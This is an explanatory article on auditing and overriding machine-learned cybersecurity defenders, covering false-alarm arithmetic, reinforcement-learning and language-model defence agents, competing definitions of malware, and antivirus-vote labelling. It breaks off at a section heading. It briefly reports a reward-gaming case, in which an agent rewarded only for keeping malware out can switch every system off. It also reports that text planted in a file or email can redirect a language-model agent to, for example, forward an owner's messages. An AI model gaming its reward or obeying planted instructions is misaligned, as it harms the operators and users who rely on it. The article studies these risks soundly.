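# Auditing and overriding machine-learned cybersecurity defences

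## What learned security defenders do

A learned defender is a security system whose decisions come at least partly from a model trained on data. It may check whether a file is malicious software (malware), select alerts for a person to review, or disconnect a computer from the network. The operator is the person or team that runs the defender and is responsible for its effects in their organisation. In a large organisation, the operator is often the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks.

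Older defences follow rules that a person can read. A signature is a pattern, such as a run of bytes, that identifies a known piece of malware, and a playbook is a fixed list of steps for responding to a particular alert. In their review *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) described the automation of the time as hard-coded and fixed in purpose, and judged that modern attacks easily get past it. A trained model can catch a file that matches no stored pattern, but nobody wrote the rule it used, so an analyst cannot look up why it flagged the file.

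### From a file to an action

Suppose a program nobody in the company has seen before arrives on an employee's laptop as an email attachment. Monitoring software on the laptop records where the file came from, which program saved it and what happened next. Security staff call these records telemetry. Other software then converts the file and its telemetry into features, which are numbers that a model can take as input. These describe properties such as the file's size, how random its bytes look and which operating system functions it calls.

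Often the defender has to judge a file before anyone runs it, a task known as static analysis. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), written partly at the security company CrowdStrike, explains why this is hard. Malware authors pad their files to make them too large to analyse, and they exploit the places where an operating system departs from its own published file format. An experienced analyst may need hours to weeks for one file, while a deployed model has to judge billions of items a day, most of which no person will ever look at.

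The model turns the features into a score, such as 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone must set a threshold to turn that score into a verdict. If the threshold is 0.90, the file counts as malicious, though the meaning of "malicious" is disputed. The defender may then quarantine the file, isolate the laptop, disable the employee's account, or only alert an analyst.

People can inspect or intervene at nearly every stage of this path, but the effect differs greatly between stages. Whoever chooses the telemetry determines what data the defender has, so a laptop without monitoring software is invisible to every later stage. An analyst can read the features and check them against the file. The step from features to score is hard to audit, because people can inspect a large neural network's weights but learn almost nothing from them. The threshold is a single number that the vendor or the operator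 can change. After the verdict, an analyst can dispute it or add the file to a list of exceptions, and the operator can delay the response action until a person approves it, or undo it later if it is reversible.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A defender produces a false positive when it flags something harmless as malicious, and a false negative when it misses something malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files, and raising it does the reverse. In practice, the scores of harmless and malicious files overlap, so no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

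How bad the false positives are depends on how rare malware is, which the defender can't control. For example, a hypothetical company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its defender detects 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,900), so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

If p is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, f largely determines this share. In the example, perfect detection would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave about 100 false alarms and the same 99 true ones, so about half the alarms would be right. A vendor's "99% detection" figure is therefore of little use by itself.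 The damage from false alarms also depends on the response that the operator has tied to the verdict. A thousand false alarms waste analysts' time if they only enter a queue, but stop the company working if each one isolates a laptop.

The people who handle these alarms have different jobs. Hubbard (2026), in *The Augmented Analyst*, divides the work of a SOC into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to confirmed threats. Organisations often outsource monitoring, either for nights and weekends or as a first line that passes serious cases to internal staff, according to Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS. Crowley also found that responders sometimes belong to the SOC and sometimes form a separate team. So the first person to see a verdict may well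 lack the authority to reverse it, and may not work for the affected company.

### Three kinds of learned defender

The defender in the example is a classifier. It outputs a verdict on one item, and a fixed rule or a person turns that verdict into an action.

A reinforcement-learning agent takes a sequence of actions on a network. Its developers train it by trial and error. A program scores the outcome of the agent's actions with a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, built one for a test network of eight machines. Every five seconds it receives a few facts about each machine, such as the number of new alerts and whether a trap has gone off, and chooses one of five actions: isolate a machine, reboot it, log its activity more closely, plant a decoy, or wait. The agent cannot directly observe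 whether a machine is compromised. An administrator's routine health check can produce the same network scan as an intruder's reconnaissance, and isolating a machine disconnects its legitimate users along with any intruder.

A learned defender's behaviour depends heavily on what it is rewarded for. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the simplest way for a reward to go wrong. An agent rewarded only for keeping malware off every system can get the maximum reward by switching every system off.

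*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders against two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines, where simulated office workers sent emails and opened files. A defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The penalty for each episode was the harm from machines the attacker had taken plus the harm from machines the defender had disabled. One reinforcement-learning agent trained on clean alerts, and another trained on alerts with 1% errors mixed in. The study compared them with a hand-written rule that acted on every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience of reading logs.

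| Defender | Mean cost, attacker on a direct route | Mean cost, attacker that explores |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent, clean training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, noisy training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Nyberg and colleagues stress that the agent with noisy training beat the hand-written rule against both attackers. But against the attacker on a direct route, doing nothing led to smaller losses than using any automated defender, because the machines the attacker took were worth less than the ones the defenders disabled. The agent with clean training was the best at keeping the attacker out, but it caused the largest losses because it kept acting on false alerts. The losses reflect a network whose owners prize availability, and the human results come from a very small sample of five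 people. The humans' advantage against the exploring attacker was nevertheless large, and it came mainly from leaving false alerts alone. Nyberg and colleagues call the approach far from practical for a real organisation.

The third kind, the language-model agent, is built on the kind of model behind chatbots. It can search logs, run analysis tools, write up an investigation and, if the operator permits, take response actions. *COHORT* (2026) counts the ability to explain actions in plain language among its advantages over reinforcement learning, though a fluent explanation can be false. Such agents are slow. Raff and colleagues describe a Cisco study in which several of them spent 46 minutes on one fairly simple piece of malware. That is fast enough for a case that a classifier has already flagged, but too slow for a first filter on billions of items. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for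 Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, so a line that an attacker has planted in a file may work as a command.

### What is in ordinary use in 2026

Security teams routinely use classifiers and have quickly adopted language models. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined SOC workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that the most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's tool without customising it; 20% build their own. Many operators are therefore responsible for a model that they did not train and may not be able to inspect.

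How far language-model agents act without human involvement is harder to establish. In a survey by Darktrace (2026), 67% of respondents reported using "agentic AI", but Darktrace sells AI security products and the term can be applied broadly. Darktrace also reports that security professionals are holding back from letting AI act autonomously until explanations improve. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a government pilot of leading models in cyber defence, in which the models' findings still had to pass through the usual human-centred process for prioritising and fixing faults.

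Reinforcement-learning agents that defend whole networks remain experimental. Du and Kiekintveld say that their "operational network" is an emulation with no real users or attackers, and they cite an earlier test in which policies trained in a simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes the British defence ministry's four-year programme on autonomous cyber defence, due to end in March 2025, as a research project.

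Automatic response with a small set of actions is now in ordinary commercial use. Microsoft sells a product that contains a device and the user accounts on it as soon as it detects a human-operated attack. Containing the device blocks its traffic in both directions. Microsoft also documents an automatic suspension of compromised accounts, and staff can later release both the device and the accounts. Lohn and colleagues concluded in 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. They had in mind an agent that could choose among many possible actions across a network, and for that kind of system their conclusion still looks about right.

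### Six requirements

For the same report, Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts from government, universities, defence research, industry and international law in Britain, the United States and Australia. They used the interviews to draw up six requirements for a trustworthy system.

- Adaptability: the system must cope with changes in the threats it faces.
- Auditability: it must log and archive its agents' decisions, and the rationale for them, so that people can review them even when events moved too fast to follow.
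- Directability: human operators must be able to redirect or terminate it.
- Observability: it must give operators enough current data, including measures of its own performance, to oversee it.
- Security: nobody must be able to steal, leak or compromise the system or its agents.
- Transferability: it must work in real environments that differ from the one it trained in.

The experts had no deployed system of this kind to judge, so the list records expectations rather than lessons from failures. It does not require anyone to understand the defender's reasons as it acts. The closest requirement is the archived rationale under auditability, which a reviewer can use afterwards. Directability combines telling a defender what to do with making it stop, though an operator could have one of these powers without the other.

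### Understanding, directing, overriding and auditing

Understanding a defender means being able to explain correctly why it reached a verdict or took an action, well enough to predict when it would have done otherwise. Directing it means setting its goals and limits in advance, through its threshold, exempt accounts and permitted actions. Overriding it means blocking, stopping, reversing or correcting one of its decisions. In an audit, an outsider uses stored evidence to reconstruct what the defender decided, which input and version produced the decision, and what followed.

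Being able to understand how a defence decides, stop it in time or undo its actions does not guarantee being able to do the others. For example, anyone can read a signature that deletes any file containing a certain run of bytes. But if it runs on ten thousand laptops and deletes within milliseconds, nobody will stop it in time, and if it keeps no copies, nobody will recover the files. By contrast, Nyberg and colleagues could not read what their agents' neural networks had learned, but each agent sent every action as one of two commands through a single interface, so cutting that connection would have stopped the agent at once.

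An operator may set a defender's threshold carefully after long testing and still have no way to release one wrongly quarantined file. A complete record may show that version 14 of a model gave a file a score of 0.93 and that the laptop went offline two seconds later, but not why the file got that score. An analyst may understand a verdict at the time but close the alert without leaving anything for an auditor to examine.

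## What counts as malware

Even with a complete record of a verdict, an auditor needs a definition of "malicious" to judge whether the verdict was right. People agree on the central examples, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them. They disagree about some programs found in ordinary offices, partly because standards bodies, security companies and researchers define malware differently, so a verdict can be correct under one definition and wrong under another.

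### Four kinds of definition

The most literal definitions depend on somebody's intent. *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) counts a program as malware if somebody built it, or put it to use, with the aim of acting against the "best interests" of at least one user, owner or administrator. Because this definition includes deployment, an intruder can turn a legitimate program into malware by installing it. An older edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27032, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Malware*, covers only software "designed with malicious intent", so a legitimate program does not become malware when someone misuses it. The essay *What is Malware?*, by a security executive who also teaches at SANS, defines malware almost entirely by use, as code that someone uses for malicious actions, and treats the code's capabilities as much less important.

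Definitions based on intent exclude accidents, and van Oorschot puts programs that do damage through bugs into a wider class, "harmful software". The weakness of these definitions is that a defender can't observe intent. Motives also vary more than the word "malicious" suggests. *Re-Conceptualising Malware* (Clarke, 2010) gives the example of a worm (a program that spreads itself across a network) whose author meant it to fight another worm. *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (Cobb and Lee, 2014) discusses "righteous malware", which serves its deployer's cause to the target's detriment.

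A second kind of definition is based on what the software does to a system. Effects are observable, at least afterwards. But if software must do harm to count as malware, a Windows virus on a machine that can't run Windows programs doesn't count. Clarke thinks a useful definition must include such dormant or misdirected items. A broad definition based on effects also includes badly written software that breaks things by mistake. Clarke sees some advantage in that, since nobody has to guess an unknown author's motives and poor software is a threat too.

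The third kind of definition is based on authorisation. NIST, the American standards agency, defines malicious code in its catalogue of security controls as software or firmware "intended to perform an unauthorized process that will have adverse impacts" on a system's confidentiality (who can read its data), integrity (whether data and programs stay as they should be) or availability (whether people can use it). This definition still depends on intent, and it leaves open who must give the authorisation. NIST's glossary also lists different definitions from other NIST publications. One requires that somebody insert the program covertly with intent to do damage, and another covers only an entity that "successfully infects a host", which excludes failed infections.

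Consent is closely related to authorisation, but people often consent to things they don't understand. Van Oorschot suggests a hypothetical test for malware: in most cases, users would refuse to run the software if they knew its purpose and possible consequences. The test covers users who clicked "agree" on a misleading screen, but somebody has to judge what a well-informed user would have wanted.

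Security vendors use a fourth kind of definition, a published list of behaviours. Microsoft describes malware as code that compromises the user's security, then names fourteen categories that cover most of it, such as ransomware, password stealers and backdoors that give an attacker remote control. A separate class, "unwanted software", covers programs that deny people choice or control. For example, a program falls into this class if it records or transmits someone's activity without notifying them and getting their consent, or if it has a setting that hides the recording.

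A potentially unwanted application (PUA) is software that a vendor considers undesirable but does not class as malware. Microsoft's PUA categories include advertising software, programs that offer to install unrelated products, and programs that try to evade security tools. Two categories, for file-sharing and cryptocurrency mining, apply only in businesses, so the same program can be a PUA at work but not at home. Another category, "poor industry reputation", covers programs that other trusted security vendors detect, so Microsoft's definition depends partly on its competitors' verdicts. Microsoft reserves the right to change the classifications without notice, so an auditor needs to know which version of the list applied on the day of the verdict.

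F-Secure's *Classification Guide* describes how the company's product responds to each class of file. The product lets a clean file run and shows a warning before a potentially unwanted application (PUA) runs, unless the user has chosen to block PUAs. It quarantines an "unwanted application", which has a significant number of undesirable behaviours, but the user can exempt it from further scans. It blocks and removes a harmful file, and the guide mentions no exemption for that class. Disputes over a program's class are therefore also about how much control its user has. Some software makers have sued over how a vendor classified their software.

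A published list lets outsiders compare a verdict with the list's wording, which is a large practical advantage. Its weakness is that the vendor decides what goes on it and needn't follow any single principle.

### A formal definition of damage

In *A General Definition of Malware*, Kramer and Bradfield (2010) define malware entirely by its effects. They reject intent as a criterion ("Malice is immaterial!") because people usually can't observe it, because malice is hard to tell from ignorance (as in a teenager's experiment), and because users care about the harm rather than the motive.

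Their starting point is a predicate, correct(s′), which holds when a software system s′ behaves as it should. They write s(s′) for the system that results when software s acts on s′. Then s directly damages s′ if both of these hold:

- correct(s′)
- not correct(s(s′))

So the system was correct before s acted and incorrect afterwards. A system that was already broken can't be damaged in this sense.

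Software can also do damage indirectly, through other software. For example, a worm might leave a company's archive alone but alter the backup program, which then corrupts the archive. Formally, s indirectly damages s′ if some third system s″ does not damage s′ by itself, but s(s″), the version that s has altered, does. The chain can have any finite number of links.

Kramer and Bradfield define malware as software that damages at least one system that either damages nothing or damages only malware. Causing damage isn't enough, because antivirus software deliberately damages worms. They compare systems that damage nothing to a civilian population and systems that damage only malware to an anti-terror force.

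This definition of malware contains the word "malware", which looks circular. They deal with that by working inwards from the assumption that everything is malware. First they clear all software that damages nothing. Next they clear software that damages only things that damage the already cleared group, such as an antivirus program that attacks only worms. They repeat this step without limit, and whatever they never clear is malware. In their logic the whole definition is a single formula:

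mal(s) if and only if s ⊨ νM(∃D(∀D(M)))

Here ∃D means "damages at least one system that", ∀D means "damages only systems that", and νM denotes the largest set M for which the description holds. All software outside that set is "benware".

The starting assumption gives harsh results in some unusual cases. If two security products break each other and nothing else, the procedure never clears either of them, so both are malware. A defender that deletes a harmless accounting program because of a false positive is also malware by the formula, since the program it damaged damages nothing. Kramer and Bradfield's separate definition of anti-malware likewise requires that it damage no benware at all. Hardly any defender that acts automatically on its verdicts could meet that standard. The formula provides no way to weigh one deleted accounting program against a thousand stopped worms, and Kramer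 and Bradfield list degrees of damage among the refinements still to come.

A more basic objection is that the definition leaves the hard part, deciding what counts as "correct", unsolved. Kramer and Bradfield say that somebody must specify correctness and that their definition works with any specification. Writing one is hard even for their own example, a program that sorts a list of integers. They propose that the output is correct if no number is larger than one that comes after it, and then ask whether this condition is strong enough. It isn't, because a program that overwrites every number with zero would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, or a program that destroys data will count as correct.

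Nobody has a complete specification of an office laptop. A password stealer may leave every program on it working as before, and then the laptop becomes "incorrect" only if its specification includes keeping passwords secret. Kramer and Bradfield's definition also still depends on intent. They explain harm as a gap between actual and *intended* behaviour, which replaces the attacker's intention with that of whoever specified the system. This seems an improvement, since an owner can write down what a system is for and an attacker is unlikely to reveal a motive. It doesn't help when two people with a claim to the same device want different things from it.

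### Specifications mined from program traces

Without a specification of correct behaviour, a defender might work from a specification of bad behaviour. *Mining Specifications of Malicious Behavior* (Christodorescu, Jha and Kruegel, 2007) describes an algorithm called MiniMal that derives one from a known piece of malware and a set of benign programs. The algorithm runs each program in a contained environment and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. It then links calls that depend on each other, such as a call that opens a file and a later call that writes to it. This produces a graph for each program, with calls as nodes and dependencies as edges. The algorithm looks for a minimal part of the malware's graph that appears in none of the benign graphs and uses that part as the specification.

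One example from Christodorescu and colleagues is Bagle.J, an email worm. The worm opens the Windows settings entry that lists programs to run at start-up, deletes the value named after itself, and closes the entry. Worms often do this clean-up before upgrading themselves. The specification keeps these three calls and records that all three refer to the same entry. It drops the instructions in between, which the worm's author could keep rewriting without changing the outcome. The researchers report that the mined specifications were qualitatively equivalent to ones that expert analysts at the security company Symantec had written by hand, and that a detector could use them to find later variants.

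An analyst can read such a specification and check a program against it, but can do much less with a neural network's weights. The specification does not define malware, however, because somebody has to know that the first sample is malicious before the comparison can start, and the result depends on which benign programs are in the set. A legitimate uninstaller may also remove its own start-up entry. If one had been among the benign programs and had made the same linked calls, the algorithm could not have kept the Bagle.J fragment as a specification.

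These specifications are also limited to safety properties, which define a program as bad if it performs a certain sequence of operations. They can't describe a failure of liveness, where something that should eventually happen never does, as when a denial-of-service attack keeps a server from answering. Christodorescu and colleagues thought in 2007 that this limit mattered only in theory, since they could describe every class of malware then current in terms of safety.

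They also argue that any program with the same full graph as a malware sample must be just as malicious, because the two interact with the operating system in indistinguishable ways. Van Oorschot disagrees, arguing that whether a program is malware depends on context as well as functionality. His example is a server for SSH, a standard way to log in to and control a remote machine. Administrators routinely install SSH servers, but an intruder may install the same one for covert access, and the two copies can make identical system calls. Van Oorschot is surely right about this, and his point limits every method that examines only the program, including methods that observe it running.

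### Hard cases

The table applies the four kinds of definition to the SSH server and some other awkward cases. It uses van Oorschot's wording for intent, Kramer and Bradfield's for effect, NIST's for authorisation and Microsoft's criteria for the vendor's list. Where the wording is ambiguous, the answers are interpretations, not official rulings.

| Is it malware? | Intent | Effect | Authorisation | Vendor's list |
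|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH server, installed by the owner | No | No | No | No |
| Same server, installed by an intruder | Yes | Yes, if the specification limits who may log in | Yes | Yes, as a backdoor |
| Signed but vulnerable driver | Only if an attacker deploys it | No, but the program that exploits it is | No, but the attacker's use of it is unauthorised | No, it belongs to a separate class |
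| Disk wiper | Depends on who runs it and why | Yes, unless the owner wants a blank disk | Depends on permission | No category of its own |
| Covert monitoring of a partner's phone | Yes | Only if the specification includes privacy | Depends on whose permission counts | Breaks the rules on notice and consent |
| Bundled adware | Disputed | Usually no | Depends on what counts as consent | No, it is a PUA |
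| Security-testing tool | Depends on who uses it | Depends on the target's specification | No, if the target's owner agreed | Yes, as a hacktool |
| Text instruction to an AI agent | Yes, if text is software | Yes, if text is software | Yes, if text is software | No entry |

A driver is a program that lets the operating system control a piece of hardware, and it often runs with the system's highest privileges. A signature shows who published the driver and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is free of faults. Attackers can exploit a faulty driver to shut down critical processes, which ordinary programs normally can't do. This case fits Kramer and Bradfield's concept of indirect damage. The driver does no damage alone, but the attacker's program uses it to break the system, so the attacker's program is the malware. The operator may still want to block the driver, and Microsoft's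 separate class for vulnerable software makes that possible without accusing the manufacturer of making malware.

A disk wiper is hard to classify for the same reason as an SSH server, but the consequences are worse. A company can use one to erase old laptops before disposing of them, so that nobody can recover the data, and a saboteur can run the same program on working machines. Microsoft lists no category for wipers, though one that poses as something harmless would count as a trojan. F-Secure's harmful class includes anything that completely blocks normal use of a device, which erasing the disk does whether the company or the saboteur runs the program.

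The vendor's list differs from the other definitions in how it treats security-testing tools. Companies hire testers to break into their own networks, and the testers use many of the same tools as criminals. Microsoft's malware category "hacktool" covers tools that *can* be used to gain unauthorised access, whoever is using them. It is defined by capability, which is nearly the reverse of the definition in *What is Malware?* This is cautious, but a defender who applies the vendor's criteria correctly can still interrupt a test that the company has paid for.

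Partner monitoring is hard to classify for a different reason. Even when all the facts are clear, the answer depends on whose interests count. The person who installs the software may own the phone, pay for it and know its passcode. Clarke considers defining malware as software that the person controlling a device did not intend to be there, but rejects this as unsatisfactory. Under that definition, partner monitoring might not count as malware, because the person controlling the phone may well be the one spying. Van Oorschot's definition gives a clearer answer because it covers the interests of "one or more users", which includes the partner who carries the phone. F-Secure's example of a PUA is a network monitoring tool that an administrator finds useful but the person at the monitored workstation may not. F-Secure's harmful class includes the theft of personal data, so covert monitoring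 of a partner could fall into either category. The choice matters because a PUA runs by default after a warning, and the person who sees the warning may be the one installing the software.

Bundled adware comes with a program the user wants and shows advertisements. The user has usually clicked through a screen that mentions it. Van Oorschot says that whether a useful program with advertisements is malware is a matter of personal viewpoint, and NIST's definition includes only "some forms of adware", without naming them. F-Secure's example of an unwanted application is a bundle of this kind with aggressive or annoying advertisements, which its product blocks automatically. Two vendors can therefore disagree about a file even when both have analysed it correctly.

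The last row concerns a sentence in an email or web page that an AI agent reads and obeys, such as an instruction to forward the owner's messages to a stranger. The writer's intent may be clear and the harm considerable, but the definitions of van Oorschot and NIST both begin with "software", and an English sentence is not software in the usual sense. Clarke, who wrote long before such agents existed, prefers to speak of "invoking" code instead of "executing" it because some code runs only through an interpreter, as a macro in a word-processing document does. One could similarly regard the language model as an interpreter and the sentence as its program. In *Malware*, a blog post on the word's meaning, Hexacorn questions whether "software" is still the same thing as when people wrote the definitions. If text does count as malware, the same sentence is harmless in a printed manual but dangerous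 when an agent with email access reads it.

### Why no detector is always right

Even with the definition settled, no program can apply it without error to every possible file. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gave the classic argument, and *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) is a journal version. The argument concerns viruses, which are programs that infect other programs by inserting possibly altered copies of themselves. Its steps are as follows.

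1. A program is a virus if and only if it infects other programs.
2. Suppose there is a detector D that takes any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
3. D is itself a program, so another program can include it and run it, even on its own code.
4. Somebody can then write a program P that runs D on P. If D answers "virus", P stops. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.
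5. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", P infects something, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.
6. This contradicts the second step, so no such detector exists.

Van Oorschot concedes that the proof may look like trickery but insists that it is valid. Changing the first step so that a program is a virus if it merely contains code that would infect something does not solve the problem. D could then correctly answer "virus" for P, but someone would still have to decide whether a given stretch of code would infect anything if it ran, which is the original problem.

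The result extends beyond viruses. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no general procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it. If a program's output includes the changes it makes to files and the data it sends, then "erases the disk" and "transmits passwords" are such properties. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real laptop has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle work through them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

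Cohen also proved that no procedure can always tell whether two altered copies of a virus are equivalent, because each copy can run the procedure and then behave in whatever way makes the answer wrong. So there is no perfect test of whether two programs are equivalent.

The argument rules out a detector that always answers and is always right. This applies to any algorithm, whether a neural network or a hand-written rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also does not establish how often a detector must fail. The program P may never appear on a real machine, and a detector could be wrong about P but right about every file that a company receives this year. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, there is a specific scheme that can detect it. For example, if a virus marks infected files with the first line 1234567, a program can refuse to run files that begin with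 that line, until the attacker changes the number.

Cohen also accepted that useful detection would involve errors. In 1984 he proposed looking for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them above a threshold, and he warned that an attacker who knew the threshold would stay below it. His proposal is similar to how machine-learned defences work now.

A detector can also avoid wrong answers by returning "don't know". If it does so for P, it makes no mistake, but P stops only on the answer "virus" and so will go on to infect something. Somebody therefore has to decide what happens to the undecided files. An allowlist, which lets only approved programs run, blocks them all but also delays every legitimate program that nobody has approved yet. Letting undecided files run avoids that delay but allows some infections.

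Cohen's proof is about infection, not harm. Tampere University's *Malware*, part of a security course, points out that the definition of a virus does not depend on whether it is harmful. Cohen's example of a legitimate virus is a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that compiles a new version of itself. It fits his definition, and programmers could not do without it. A perfect virus detector, if one were possible, would flag the compiler, and a person would still have to approve it.

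### What a file can settle

Software can determine conclusively from a file's contents whether the file is identical to a known sample, contains a given run of bytes, or has a valid signature from its publisher. The contents can also give good evidence of what a program can do, such as erase a disk or log in to other machines, though Rice's theorem means that no method can establish this for every file. If a program can encrypt documents and display a demand for payment, that is nearly enough to classify it as ransomware, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory has a legitimate use for that combination.

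A file's contents do not show who installed it, whether the device's owner agreed, whose device it is, or what the device is for. Those facts decide most of the cases in the table, so a defender without them would be limited even if malware detection were decidable. Suppose the same SSH server is on 1,000 machines, installed by owners on 970 and by intruders on 30. A classifier that receives only the file must give all 1,000 copies the same score, so it will either miss 30 intrusions or raise 970 false alarms, whatever its threshold, size or computing power. In general, if a fraction q of a file's copies are malicious, such a classifier misclassifies at least the smaller of q and 1 − q of all copies.

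More information does help. Telemetry may show that the server was installed through an administrator's usual tool, or at three in the morning by an account that had never installed anything. The operator can supply a list of approved remote-access programs, the dates of a security test and the machines it covers, or an order to erase a batch of laptops. Some of this information exists only inside the organisation, so a vendor that trains its model on files from thousands of customers won't have it. Technical records aren't enough to classify software that monitors a partner, because somebody must first decide that the consent of the person carrying the phone is what counts.

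## How malware labels are made for training

To train a classifier, somebody must apply a definition of malware to perhaps several million files and give each a single label, usually 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The training software runs the model on a file, compares the model's score with the label and adjusts the model to narrow the gap. A common measure of the gap is the log loss, which for a label y and a score s is −y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s). A score of 0.93 gives a loss of 0.07 if the label is 1 but 2.66 if it is 0, so if a malicious file with that score is wrongly labelled 0, the software makes a large adjustment in the wrong direction.

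Training fits the scores to the labels without using the definition of malware. With enough data, each score moves towards the share of similar files labelled 1. If 1 means "at least five antivirus products flagged this file", a score of 0.93 means at best that at least five products would flag about 93% of similar files. That is much closer to Microsoft's category of "poor industry reputation" than to any definition based on intent, effect or authorisation.

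Experts could not label this many files by hand. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites an estimate that an expert needs about 10 hours to characterise one malicious file. At that rate, a dataset of 3.2 million files would take about 16,000 working years.

### Votes from antivirus engines

Researchers usually label files by a vote among antivirus products. The VirusTotal service scans an uploaded file with dozens of these products, called engines, and reports what each one found. *RawMal-TF* (Bálik, Jureček and Stamp, 2025) reports a count of 73 engines. An engine that detects something returns a name, such as Trojan:Win32.Androm.abc, and researchers apply a rule that turns the number of detections into a label.

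Anderson and Roth (2018) released *EMBER*, a dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files, and the test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files. They labelled a file benign if no antivirus vendor detected it and malicious if more than 40 did. They describe the dataset as relatively "easy".

Its successor, *EMBER2024*, uses a much lower threshold. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3,238,315 files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. They labelled a file malicious if at least five engines without known ties to each other detected it, and benign if no engine did in a scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded files that met neither condition.

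Some antivirus engines are not independent of one another. *MalDICT* (Joyce, Raff and colleagues, 2023) identified 11 products that use Bitdefender's engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. Detections from all 11 may therefore reflect a single engine's verdict. According to Raff and Nicholas, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also found that some engines appear to change their verdicts to match others.

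If 24 of 70 antivirus engines flag a file, and 5 of the 24 detection names contain words such as "adware", the file's label depends on the labelling rule.

| Rule | Benign | Malicious | Label for this file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0 engines | More than 40 | Neither |
| EMBER2024 | 0 engines in a later scan | At least 5 unrelated engines | Malicious |
| A common 30% rule | 0 engines | More than 30% | Malicious |
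| 2016 delivery-campaign study | Separate list of known software | At least 30%, with at most 10% of names suggesting unwanted software | Unwanted |

The EMBER2024 result assumes that at least five of the 24 engines are unrelated. The last rule comes from *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* by Kwon, Srinivas and colleagues (2016), who studied programs that silently download other programs on remote command. They searched the names that engines gave each file for twelve keywords, including "adware", "toolbar", "riskware" and "not-a-virus". They classed a file as potentially unwanted if at least 30% of engines flagged it and more than 10% of the names contained a keyword. Here, 24 of 70 engines (34%) flagged the file and 5 of the 24 names (21%) contain a keyword, so it meets both conditions.

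Small changes would alter that result. If four engines withdrew their detections, the detection rate would fall to 29% and Kwon and colleagues would class the file as neither malware nor unwanted. If three vendors dropped the word "adware" from their names, only 8% of the names would contain a keyword and the file would be labelled malware. It would also be labelled malware if someone reimplementing the rule divided the five names containing a keyword by all 70 engines instead of the 24 that returned a name. An auditor therefore needs the exact rule and the original scan results, not just a statement that the labels came from VirusTotal.

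The choice between malicious and unwanted also affects a large share of files. Kwon and colleagues identified 1,228 malware samples and 15,350 unwanted programs. The 30% test alone would have labelled all 16,578 malicious, though 93% of them were adware or something similar under the fuller rule. A classifier trained on those labels would mostly learn to recognise unwanted software, and an operator who used it to delete files automatically would mostly delete programs that some users had chosen to install.

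### Turning vendors' names into families

A malware family is a group of malicious files that derive from the same source code. Knowing the family helps an analyst judge what a file probably does and how to clean up after it. But vendors name families more or less independently, and *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 aliases for the WannaCry ransomware alone.

AVClass, a free tool from 2016, tries to resolve the confusion. It splits the name each engine gives a file into words, removes those that carry no family information, merges known aliases and picks the family with the most votes. *AVCLASS2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) extended the tool to describe a file's class, behaviour and format as well. For example, AVClass2 turns "downldr" and "dloader" into the single tag "downloader", and discards "trojan" because vendors now use the word for almost anything.

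AVClass2 then applies rules that add implied tags. If two engines label a file as a worm and three others label it as self-spreading, the tool counts five votes for self-spreading, since every worm spreads itself. Other rules are based on statistics. If 95% of the files in the Virut family have the tag "virus", the tool can add it to the remaining 5%. This guess is sensible, but no engine tagged those files that way, and anyone tracing a training label back to its evidence should be able to see that the tag was inferred.

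ClarAVy, the tool that Joyce and colleagues built for *MalDICT*, parses vendors' malware names more carefully, with separate instructions for 882 name formats from 90 products. It also merges the votes of related engines. It still depends on what the engines report, so if most of them are wrong about a file, better parsing can't recover the right label.

### Checking the votes against expert reports

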